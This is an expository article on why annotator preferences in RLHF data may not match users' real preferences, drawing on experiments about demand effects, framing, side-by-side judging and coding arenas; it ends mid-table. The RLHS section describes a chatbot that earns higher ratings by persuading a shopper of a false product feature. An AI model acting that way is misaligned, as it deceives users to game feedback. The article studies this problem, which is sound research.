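J is the total reward the system can expect to earn, with later rewards counting for less. J(best) is the most it could earn after training on any set of preferences over the same clips. δ is the annotator's error about the value of an action, and γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. The loss can be at most 10 times δ if γ is 0.9, and at most 100 times δ if γ is 0.99. These worst-case limits assume that annotators choose without random error and that the system can learn a separate action for every situation.

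In simulations on a small grid with cliffs, training on a simulated annotator's preferences usually worked better when the annotator knew how often the agent moved randomly. When the agent never moved randomly, the average return was 7.92 with an annotator who knew this and 3.47 with one who thought half of the moves would be random. But when the agent moved randomly a tenth of the time, the return was higher with an annotator who wrongly assumed it never did (3.11) than with one who knew the true rate (1.47).

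A similar problem could arise with AI agents that carry out long tasks. An annotator might prefer a modest plan for rewriting a program because they expect the AI to fail at an ambitious one. If the AI is more capable than they think, their choices will train it to choose plans that are too modest. A user looking at a finished, working program doesn't have to guess whether the AI could carry out the plan.

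### Guessing what the researcher wants

A demand effect is a change in behaviour caused by what participants think the researcher wants. Psychologists have worried about these effects since at least the 1960s, and they are an obvious alternative explanation for the results above. For instance, participants in the bargaining experiments might have acted more fairly because they guessed that the researchers hoped to see fairness.

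Researchers can't directly observe how people would choose if they didn't want to please anyone. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) therefore proposes deliberately pushing participants in both directions. In a game about giving money away, the researcher tells some people that participants are expected to give more than they normally would, and tells others that participants are expected to give less. If people tend to follow such hints, and the hints are stronger than any already in the experiment, the natural level of giving must lie between the two groups' averages.

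The method can also give a range for a treatment's effect. Pushing the treated group down and the control group up gives the lowest plausible effect, and doing the reverse gives the highest. de Quidt and colleagues applied this to a dull task in which people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, either for a small payment per hundred points or for no extra pay. With mild hints in opposite directions, payment increased effort by between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. Asking people outright for a favour widened the range to between 0.23 and 1.21, but payment still clearly increased effort.

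Across 11 common tasks and about 19,000 people, the mild hints produced an average gap of 0.13 standard deviations between people encouraged to choose higher amounts and people encouraged to choose lower ones. In most tasks the gap was not statistically significant. Telling people that they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher or lower amount produced a much larger gap, averaging 0.6 standard deviations and reaching 1.06 in one task. In a choice between two answers that would otherwise split evenly, the average gaps would be about 6 or 7 percentage points for a mild hint and 30 points for a direct request.

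De Quidt and colleagues also tested whether people go along with such requests. In one experiment, participants chose once without a hint and again after a direct request. About 65 per cent moved in the requested direction, 30 per cent didn't change, and 5 per cent moved in the opposite direction. Crowdworkers responded much like a more representative panel of Americans, even though needing good approval ratings to get work might make them especially eager to please.

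Later studies have mostly found small effects too. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could use direct requests to hide well-known findings. People usually overvalue a small chance of winning and undervalue a large one, so the researchers asked some participants to bid less than usual for a one-in-ten chance of winning $10, and others to bid more than usual for a nine-in-ten chance. Students still overvalued the first lottery, offering an average of $1.74 when it was worth $1 on average, and undervalued the second, offering $6.11 when it was worth $9.

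Winichakul and colleagues couldn't eliminate or reverse any of the effects they expected to find, either with students or with two groups of online workers. But in the larger online samples, opposing requests could create an apparent effect where previous research had found none. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found no such effects among 2,254 people, even though participants received explicit hints. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude from the evidence so far that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

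This is a good reply to the suspicion that people in experiments just do what the researcher wants. It is less reassuring about annotation, because experimenters usually try to hide their hypothesis, while developers give annotators long instructions about what to prefer. The effect of a direct request is therefore probably a better guide to how annotators behave than the effect of a mild hint. Developers want annotators to follow instructions, but this becomes a problem when the instructions favour something that users don't want.

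Even a mild hint could affect a reward model, because the model depends on the sizes of effects as well as their directions. A shift of six or seven points in how often people choose the more detailed answer would rarely mislead a psychologist about whether people like detail, but it could change which of two closely matched answers the model scores higher.

Demand effects probably don't fully explain the bargaining results. De Quidt and colleagues found that mild hints produced a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations among people responding to offers in the ultimatum game. Treiman and colleagues found larger differences, roughly 0.36 to 0.7, although nobody had told their participants which way to choose. The comparison is rough because Treiman and colleagues averaged many choices by each person, which reduces random variation and makes a difference look larger in standard deviations. Whether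 demand effects are the cause may hardly matter to a developer, because an annotator who wants to please the company and one who wants to improve the AI may both choose differently from how they would choose for themselves.

### When nothing depends on the choice

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. It can occur even when people aren't trying to please anyone. Someone comparing two holiday plans might honestly prefer the one that visits five cities in a week, but choose the quieter one when they have to pay for the trip and carry the luggage.

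Annotators are paid, but their choices are usually hypothetical, because they normally earn the same whichever answer they prefer and don't have to follow the advice, run the code or send the email. Higher pay might make them more careful, but their choices would still be hypothetical. A bonus for agreeing with other annotators would give them something to lose, but their best strategy would then be to predict what the others will say.

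De Quidt and colleagues randomly made some choices hypothetical and others real, and found that people responded to hints about equally in both cases, if anything slightly more when money was involved. This surprised them, since one might expect people to follow hints more readily when nothing depends on their choice. They suggest that the sums may have been too small to matter, or that people who are paid feel more obliged to the researcher.

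In the key-pressing task, however, people who received no extra pay for their effort responded about three and a half times as strongly to a direct request as people who were paid by results, though mild hints produced no such difference. This may be because pressing keys for ten minutes is tiring, so people weigh the effort against the reward, while moving a slider to give away a few cents takes no effort whether or not the money is real. Checking a long answer properly also takes work, while judging a short one is more like moving the slider. Annotators with nothing at stake may therefore be more open to influence, or more inclined to skip the checking, on the tasks that need the most effort.

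These experiments show how stakes affect people's response to hints, but not whether hypothetical choices match real ones. A group could resist every hint and still mispredict what its members would do with real stakes. The stakes were also far lower than in many decisions people make with an AI's help, such as whether to take a medicine or accept a job. If higher stakes make people accept more unfair offers, they may also make people care less about how an answer sounds and more about whether it works, but small-stakes games can't establish that.

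### Which training data are most at risk

The risk is greatest when developers use recorded behaviour to predict what people will do, especially in situations where people often don't do what they know they should, such as bargaining or stopping at yellow lights. People who know that an AI is learning from them may behave more as they think they should, and a model trained on the recordings will then predict that everyone behaves that way. Developers can't easily correct this by giving annotators clearer instructions, because asking people to behave normally is itself a hint about what the developer wants.

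Being observed and having nothing at stake do less harm to demonstrations of how an AI should act, since a little extra fairness or care may be welcome. These demonstrations can still mislead if the setting makes people so cautious that they are unhelpful, or if the people training the AI have aims that its users don't share. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter, after only 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages.

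The risk to preference data depends on what annotators are judging. An annotator who runs a program's tests will get the same result whether or not anyone is watching. Judgments about tone, fairness, caution or how much an AI should attempt on its own leave more room for annotators to choose what they think the AI should learn or can manage. Developers also have more trouble noticing mistakes in these judgments, because there is no test to run and other annotators working under the same conditions are likely to be biased in the same direction.

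## How much of a recorded preference comes from the way it was asked?

The wording and layout of a question could influence even annotators who knew nothing about AI training and had to live with the answers they chose. Annotators have to click something to reach the next item, so every item they complete gets a response. The click alone doesn't show whether they had a preference before being asked, or whether they would have chosen the same answer if the question had been worded or laid out differently.

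### Answering without an opinion

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people often contradicted themselves when they answered the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues, their answers were so weakly related that many people seemed to have no opinion and to be choosing almost at random. Political scientists call such responses non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that AI preference data contain many of them. They note that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

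An annotation task that requires a choice can record a preference the annotator doesn't have. Someone who sees two equally good replies to "thank you", with no button for a tie, has to pick one. If annotators then choose at random, the choices split evenly and a reward model gives the two replies about the same score, so the damage is small. But undecided people don't always choose at random. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a well-known experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and explained their choice by differences in quality that didn't exist. Developers can offset a bias toward one position by shuffling the answers, but they can't shuffle length or tone in the same way. If undecided annotators tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model will learn to score longer answers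 higher.

### Preferences made on the spot

People who care about a question may still not have an answer ready. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that they often construct a preference while answering, from whatever comes to mind. He and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated the classic evidence for this, the preference reversal, with gambles in 1971. When offered a likely small win or an unlikely large one, people often choose the likely win but put a higher price on the other gamble. The usual explanation is that a price is a sum of money, so naming one draws attention to the size of the prize. Neither response is careless, but a researcher who recorded only choices would rank the gambles differently from one who recorded only prices.

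The wording of a question and the form of the response can affect which preference an annotator records. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare clips from a driving game in which a car lost a point for every move, gained a point for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its goal. The car might score more points in one clip but make better decisions in the other, so it was reasonable to prefer either. Changing only the question shifted people's choices towards the standard the researchers had in mind, although the shift was statistically significant only in some settings. The researchers see this as useful because developers can word a question to suit the algorithm that will learn from the answers. It also means that the choices partly reflect a question that the system's eventual users will not be asked.

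Wu tested whether annotators would report that their choices had been swapped. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, told them they had chosen it, and asked why it was better. People reported only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining that the name "morning star" came from the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, for being specific and accurate.

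People can choose sensibly between two unfamiliar texts and then forget which one they picked, or notice the swap and not bother to object, so failing to object doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. Some of Wu's participants gave reasons that fitted their original answer without mentioning that a different one was on the screen. The experiment is better evidence against using written explanations to check annotators' work, because explanations for swapped answers were as long as those for unswapped answers and took as much time to write.

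### Seeing two answers or one

Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. According to Read the Sequences, a website that republishes essays on rationality, people who saw only one dictionary offered on average $24 for the smaller or $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered on average $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger.

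Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. The number of entries therefore has little influence until people can compare it with a second dictionary's. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein, who reviewed many such studies, call this the evaluability hypothesis. They distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see the options together, from separate evaluation, in which they see one at a time. According to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, people judging one option compare it with what they consider average for its kind, while people judging two mainly compare them with each other.

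Most preference data come from joint evaluation, in which a rater compares answers side by side, whereas a user typically sees one answer. Suppose someone asks what to check before buying a used car. Answer A lists four important checks in clear prose, and answer B lists eight but rambles. A reader who sees only one answer can tell whether it rambles, but a reader who knows little about cars won't notice that answer A leaves out four checks. In the table, completeness makes up 70 per cent of the score when the answers are side by side and 20 per cent when a reader sees only one. Clarity makes up the rest.

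| | Completeness | Clarity | Score side by side | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Answer B | 8 | 6 | 7.4 | 6.4 |

The annotator prefers B by 1.9 points. If these points were Bradley–Terry scores, annotators would choose B about 87 per cent of the time, and a reward model would learn to favour it. Yet users who received B would rate it 1.6 points lower than other users would rate A. This is concept shift, so more comparisons wouldn't correct it.

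Separate ratings aren't necessarily better training data, because a user who was happy with A may buy a car with a fault that B would have helped them find. Hsee (1998) found an even clearer mistake in separate evaluation. People who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. But comparison can also exaggerate differences that hardly matter, such as a slightly livelier tone. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) discusses which kind of evaluation is the better guide, using examples collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One is a choice between a candidate for Congress who would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction and a candidate who would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions.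 The first tends to do better in joint evaluation and the second in separate evaluation, and it isn't obvious which result voters should trust.

Ecological validity here concerns only how well side-by-side choices predict users' reactions in actual use. Choices that predict those reactions poorly can still be a good guide to what would serve users, so developers need to know which of the two they are trying to predict.

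### Do annotators agree with themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to find out whether annotators' responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude carries no information about the annotator's values, and they would discard it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference carries some information, but it depends on what the annotator happened to be thinking about. They would ask the question more carefully.
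- A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the process, such as an annotator who misunderstood the scale or didn't read the answer. They would fix the page or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values, even if the annotator is still rather unsure. They would train on these.

To tell them apart, they propose checking whether annotators give the same response to the same item at different times, to equivalent wordings, and to the same two answers in the opposite order. A fourth check is whether an annotator takes a consistent position across different items that concern the same value. On a 100-point scale, the score for the first check could be:

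consistency = repeated items with ratings no more than 15 points apart / all repeated items

For a choice between two answers, ratings would count as consistent only if they matched exactly, so an annotator who chose at random would score about 0.5 for consistency. Low consistency over time suggests that annotators have no real opinion on the question (a "non-attitude"). If their answers change with the wording, that suggests they formed the preference while answering (a "constructed preference").

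They applied some of these checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and rated the replies on a slider from 1 to 100. Among 683 pairs of similar items rated by the same person, 136 (19.9 per cent) had ratings at least 15 points apart. That percentage depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and an appendix using a much larger pool gives 54.9 per cent. Some of the 136 differences may also be reasonable. The prompt was identical in 135 of these pairs but the reply in only 65, and people can like one reply more than another.

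Better evidence comes from 44 pairs of ratings in which the prompt, reply and model were the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive. A reply that just repeated the user's message received 47 and then 1, presumably because the annotator hadn't read it properly the first time.

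The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic messages as non-attitudes. This is limited evidence, because they used that label largely when they couldn't imagine a stable preference about a response's content. PRISM participants also rated rival replies to the same message, so they might have rated the same greeting lower when it appeared beside a warmer one.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, yet 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In four other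 pairs, one prompt seemed clearly more harmful, but in 7.9 per cent of the paired ratings the other prompt scored more than 15 points higher.

The averages for each pair matter more to a developer who pools many annotators. Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22 per cent of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart, because those differences nearly cancelled out. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, a 15-point shift that pooling can't remove. The wording may have caused the shift, or the requests could really differ, if some people thought that maximising power sounded more legitimate than overriding controls.

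Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent half of annotators were more permissive, rating harm 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. They elsewhere describe this as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, but removing half of the annotators would move the overall average by only about half as much. They also report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. In the appendix, they describe a simulation with panels of five annotators but give only counts. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed 11. Any random half of the annotators would probably reverse some close verdicts too, so these numbers are hard to interpret without that comparison.

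Reading prompts closely can also lower a person's score on the consistency measure behind both results. The measure divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. It doesn't use repeated questions. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 95 therefore counts as highly consistent, while someone who distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for instructions counts as less consistent and will also give lower ratings on average. Some of the "permissive" annotators may have been reading the prompts more closely.

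Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many annotation tasks probably do record stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better, and they don't want developers to abandon RLHF. They agree that a person who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. They acknowledge that their classifications involved judgment, that a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and that seven pairs of prompts are too few to generalise from. They looked closely only at inconsistent PRISM responses, so they can't say how common non-attitudes are overall, and they don't know whether discarding inconsistent responses would produce a better reward model.

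*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a more direct estimate of how often people change their minds, although it involved only ten people. They compared pairs of chatbot answers, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later, and preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of cases. The figure was 73.9 per cent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". If we ignore ties and assume all the pairs were equally difficult, we would expect 68 per cent from people who choose their usual favourite four times out of five (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The Bradley–Terry model assumes roughly this kind of real but very noisy preference.

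Even perfectly consistent annotators could mislead a developer. Ghafouri and colleagues mention someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant something else. With Hsee's dictionaries, a buyer might consistently offer more for the larger one when both were shown together, and more for the smaller one when each was shown alone. That buyer would pass a test of consistency over time in either setting, but the prices from one setting would be wrong for the other.

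### Different screens, and the same words aloud

Researchers studied these effects in simpler labelling tasks before chatbots became the main concern. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. One layout put all the options on a single screen. Two asked about hate speech and offensive language on consecutive screens, in either order. In the other two, people judged their whole batch of tweets for one label before going through it again for the other.

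The tweets and definitions were the same throughout, but the proportion labelled as hate speech ranged from 26.8 per cent with both labels on a single screen to 33.5 per cent when people judged the whole batch for hate speech first. The proportion labelled as offensive language ranged from 51.6 to 59.0 per cent, and was also lowest with the single screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that most people use this layout because it needs the fewest clicks. Its rates may be low because people feel they have finished after ticking one box, whereas separate questions make them consider each label.

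The layouts also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a small language model by today's standards, on the data from each layout. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the offensive-language predictions of models from the four multi-screen layouts agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with those of the single-screen model at only 0.68 to 0.75. Accuracy differed modestly, ranging from 77.2 to 80.2 per cent on a test set that combined labels from all five layouts. Models didn't do better on labels from their own layout, so saying that each had learned its own definition of offensiveness would overstate the effect.

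Changing from text to speech may have a larger effect. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 conversations from PRISM, each with two possible replies. One group of raters read the replies, and another heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. About nine people in each group rated each reply from 1 to 100. The two groups gave the higher average rating to the same reply in 53 of the 100 conversations, close to the 50 expected by chance.

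Some of the disagreement must be noise. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio, where 1 would mean no noise. If the differences between replies were as reliable as the ratings, and reading and listening produced the same preferences, the groups should have agreed about 78 per cent of the time. Noise probably lowered agreement further, because differences are usually noisier than the ratings themselves and many of the replies were close in quality. Agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only pairs with a clear winner. But they also found that the effect of hearing the replies varied between conversations by more than noise would explain.

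The winner changed between text and audio in 68 per cent of cases when a message made sense only after reading the previous turn, compared with 35 per cent when it made sense by itself. Both groups read the earlier conversation as text, so the audio group had to connect what they were hearing with what they had read. The audio group's written comments referred more often to the user and to help, while the text group wrote more about detail. Longer replies received higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was about 40 per cent larger in text, where people can skim a long reply instead of having to listen to all of it.

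The results apply to synthetic speech, innocuous topics and raters in the United States, and they might differ for replies written to be spoken. But developers of voice assistants often convert text datasets into speech, as Broukhim and colleagues did. Those developers can't safely assume that people will prefer the same reply when they hear it as when they read it.

### Ratings, rankings and prices

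Developers could ask for a rating of each answer instead of a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that both people and AI raters sometimes chose one answer but gave the other a higher rating. This looks like Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversal, but the ratings in these cases tended to be close, so some of the contradictions may be noise.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) offers some evidence of a systematic difference, though only for AI judges. It asked language models to judge answers only on whether they followed instructions. Assertive, wordy or flattering answers swayed the models more when they compared two answers than when they scored each one separately. The models also tended not to declare a tie between equally good answers. People might behave the same way, since a small difference in confidence is easier to notice when both answers are visible,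 but experiments on language models can't establish that.

*What Is Missing* (2026) points out that when two answers get the same rating, a model can't learn anything from that pair. A forced choice avoids this, but if the annotator had no preference, the extra data are useless.

Researchers can also ask people how much the better answer is worth. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five people priced their preferences in more than 25,000 comparisons. They said this took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing alone. Models trained on the prices had a mean squared error about 56 per cent smaller than models trained on plain choices. The prices therefore contain information about the strength of preferences that plain choices leave out. They may also contain hypothetical bias if nobody had to pay the price they named.

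Asking for a score instead of a choice doesn't necessarily remove the effects of comparison. The instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tell people to score each of two answers independently, but both appear on the same screen. If Hsee is right about how people judge, they will find this difficult, because the second answer changes what they notice in the first. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a process that separates the two tasks more clearly. Annotators first score each answer for factual grounding, safety and format, and then compare the answers side by side for overall quality, so the overall judgment still comes from joint evaluation. Developers would have to show each annotator only one of the two answers to find out how it strikes someone who sees no alternative.

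## Do preferences given in comparison tasks match those of people doing their own work?

Annotators usually compare answers to other people's questions, and they rarely find out whether the answers worked. Most of the evidence on whether this matters comes from programming, where researchers can record which answer a person used.

### Customers' prompts and academic prompts

The first well-known comparison was between models trained on different kinds of prompts. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, largely on prompts that customers had typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared InstructGPT with two other versions of its base model, GPT-3, one trained on FLAN and the other on T0. Both are public collections of academic language tasks rewritten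 as instructions. Contractors who judged the models' answers to prompts from new customers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent, with a margin of error of four points.

These figures exaggerate the effect of the prompts, because InstructGPT had also gone through RLHF and the other two models had not. An intermediate model makes a fairer comparison, since it had only learned to imitate contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. The FLAN model beat this model 29.8 per cent of the time and the T0 model 26.8 per cent, although each had trained on about a million examples. InstructGPT beat it 73.4 per cent of the time.

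Ouyang and colleagues think the mix of tasks explains much of this advantage. Academic collections favour tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18 per cent of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. This difference in tasks would be covariate shift. Some of the advantage may also come from the contractors' tastes, because the same team wrote the training answers and judged the results.

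The study provides little evidence of what the customers themselves preferred. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted. The customers were also using a page for trying out models, where people may ask different things than they would in a finished product.

### Choosing code in one's own editor

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, recorded which AI suggestions developers chose while writing their own code. They released a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. When a developer paused, the extension showed two possible continuations from different AI models. The developer could press Tab to insert the top one, Shift+Tab to insert the bottom one, or ignore both and keep typing. Each insertion counted as a vote, and the developer learned which models had produced the suggestions only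 after voting. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

Unlike an annotator's choice, each vote put code into the developer's own file. Developers didn't have to vote, and most of the more than 4.5 million suggestions led to no vote. Optional voting avoids recording preferences that people don't have, but it also limits the data to moments when at least one suggestion seemed worth using.

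Chi and colleagues compared their ranking of the models with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask anything they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. They also compared it with three static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a computer scores. The table shows the rank correlations, with approximate 95 per cent ranges calculated for ten models using Fisher's transformation.

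| Ranking compared with Copilot Arena's | Rank correlation | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding questions | 0.62 | 0.0 to 0.9 |
| Chatbot Arena, all questions | 0.48 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| Closest static benchmark | 0.10 | −0.6 to 0.7 |

The other two benchmarks had correlations of −0.10 and −0.15. Some comparisons included only eight of the ten models, which makes the ranges even wider. With ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so even the highest correlation falls just short. The order of the three results is plausible, but the study is too small to establish it.

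Near-ties add to the uncertainty. Five models in the middle of Copilot Arena's ranking had almost equal scores, and reversing their order alone would lower a perfect correlation to 0.76. The best and worst models were only 0.22 apart on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the best would beat the worst in about 55 per cent of votes.

The models look so similar partly because users chose the top suggestion 86 per cent of the time. Chi and colleagues randomised the order, so this didn't favour any model, but it made the differences between them look smaller. Suppose that 72 per cent of votes went to the top suggestion whatever it contained, and that the other 28 per cent depended on quality. The top suggestion would then win 86 per cent of the time (72 plus half of 28), and a model that won 55 per cent of all its votes would have won nearly 70 per cent of those that depended on quality. Users took a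 median of six seconds to accept the top suggestion, so they probably weren't pressing Tab by reflex. They may have been taking the first suggestion that was good enough, which is a sensible way to work but not what developers ask annotators to do.

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch with benchmarks among 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the model with the higher benchmark scores had less satisfied users. But static benchmarks don't involve people comparing answers, so these mismatches are not evidence that annotators' choices differ from users' choices. The comparison with Chatbot Arena is more relevant, and it showed moderate agreement.

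### Why the rankings might differ

The users, tasks and interface all differed between Copilot Arena and Chatbot Arena, so the correlation of 0.62 can't show which of these differences mattered. Copilot Arena's users were people willing to install an experimental extension. They always had code on the screen, and most of the suggestions had to fit into a gap in it. Only 40 per cent of Chatbot Arena's coding questions included code, and 2.6 per cent were requests to fill a gap. Chatbot Arena's users also read whole answers, often with explanations, while Copilot Arena's users glanced at a few lines.

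The models also differed slightly. Many chat models were nearly unusable for filling gaps in code until Chi and colleagues let them repeat some of the surrounding code and then deleted the repetition. On a standard test, this raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 7 to 49 per cent. Copilot Arena's ranking therefore partly reflects how well each model worked with this method.

Chi and colleagues split their votes by kind of task and by programming language, then counted how often one model's win rate against another changed by more than about 17 percentage points. Win rates changed this much in 31 per cent of cases between work on websites or servers and algorithm puzzles, but in only 7 per cent between Python and other languages. Each pair of models had only about 260 votes on average, and fewer after splitting, so some of the changes are probably noise. The contrast still suggests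 that the kind of task matters much more than the programming language. If so, part of the disagreement with Chatbot Arena is covariate shift, but the study doesn't show whether the same developer would choose differently between the same two pieces of code on a website.

Waiting time is harder to reproduce on an annotation page. Copilot Arena's users were less likely to accept either suggestion when both arrived slowly, but speed couldn't affect which one they chose, because the extension waited for both before showing them. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, subtitled "The People Want Speed", reports on a later and much larger arena inside a code editor. Cognition warned users not to expect the same results as on web-based arenas, partly because people using its arena were finding bugs and running commands over conversations of three to six turns.

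The final results, in Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), only partly fit the subtitle. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, finished seven points behind the much larger GPT-5.5, a gap at which GPT-5.5 would win about 51 per cent of their contests. But Grok Code Fast 1, also built for speed, came last.

### Shorter edits and longer completions

In chat comparisons, people usually prefer longer answers. But when Copilot Arena's users asked for changes to existing code, they tended to prefer the models that wrote shorter responses, according to Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena. The users highlighted some code, typed a short instruction (the median was 34 characters) and chose between two proposed edits. The result is based on more than 3,000 votes on six models.

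This could be a real difference between chat and work. A developer has to check every changed line and maintain the code afterwards, while someone comparing chat answers can enjoy the extra detail without having to use it. But Arena cautions that the result may reflect the quality of the models. With only six models, one good model that happens to be brief could produce much of the pattern.

People working in an editor sometimes prefer longer output. When Chi and colleagues estimated the effects of length and model together for code completions, longer completions did better (a coefficient of 0.21, with a 95 per cent range of 0.11 to 0.32). A long completion may save typing, whereas a long edit may alter code that already worked. An AI developer who penalised length everywhere because shorter edits did better would probably make completions worse.

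### Seeing the code run

People often misjudge whether code is correct when they only read it. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore built *BigCodeArena*, a website that runs two models' programs before people vote, so they can play both versions of a game they asked for or click the buttons on a web page. The site collected more than 14,000 conversations, and the researchers analysed 4,731 votes from those with at least two turns in which the code had run.

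Zhuo and colleagues used AI judges, not people, to test the effect of running the code. They asked 15 models to predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then with the program's output, such as a screenshot or an error message. Thirteen of the 15 became more accurate. GPT-4o improved from 54.6 to 63.8 per cent. Guessing among the three possible verdicts would give about 33 per cent. The best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, improved from 56.4 to 76.5 per cent on diagrams, which are hard to picture from code. One model fell from 57.3 to 46.8 per cent overall, which suggests that it couldn't make good use of the screenshots.

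These gains suggest that people's votes depended partly on information in the output that the judges couldn't get from the code. Annotators who only read code would probably miss some of this information too, but the study had no group who voted without running the programs. BigCodeArena's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, so running the code didn't overturn the order, though this figure is also based on very few models.

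Trying a program briefly is still different from using it. In 72 per cent of the recorded sessions, people interacted with the result for 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to notice a blank page, but probably not to find a bug that appears only when two customers place an order at once.

### Rating an answer before and after the outcome

Some answers can't be judged properly until the user has acted on them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. They distinguish a judgement based on foresight, which depends on what the user expects to happen, from one based on hindsight. In simplified form:

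foresight value = Σ b(s) U(s)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having an 8K screen, and U(s) is how good the purchase would be in that case. The user's belief after the conversation is b(s), while p(s) is a probability that the conversation can't influence. Suppose the television is worth +1 to a shopper if it has an 8K screen and −1 if it doesn't, and the true chance that it has one is 30 per cent. The hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the chatbot persuades the shopper that the chance is 90 per cent, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the chatbot gets a higher rating even though the television is no better.

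Liang and colleagues trained one version of a chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome. An AI model playing the shopper gave both kinds of feedback. The researchers then recruited 200 people online to test the chatbots. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

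| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
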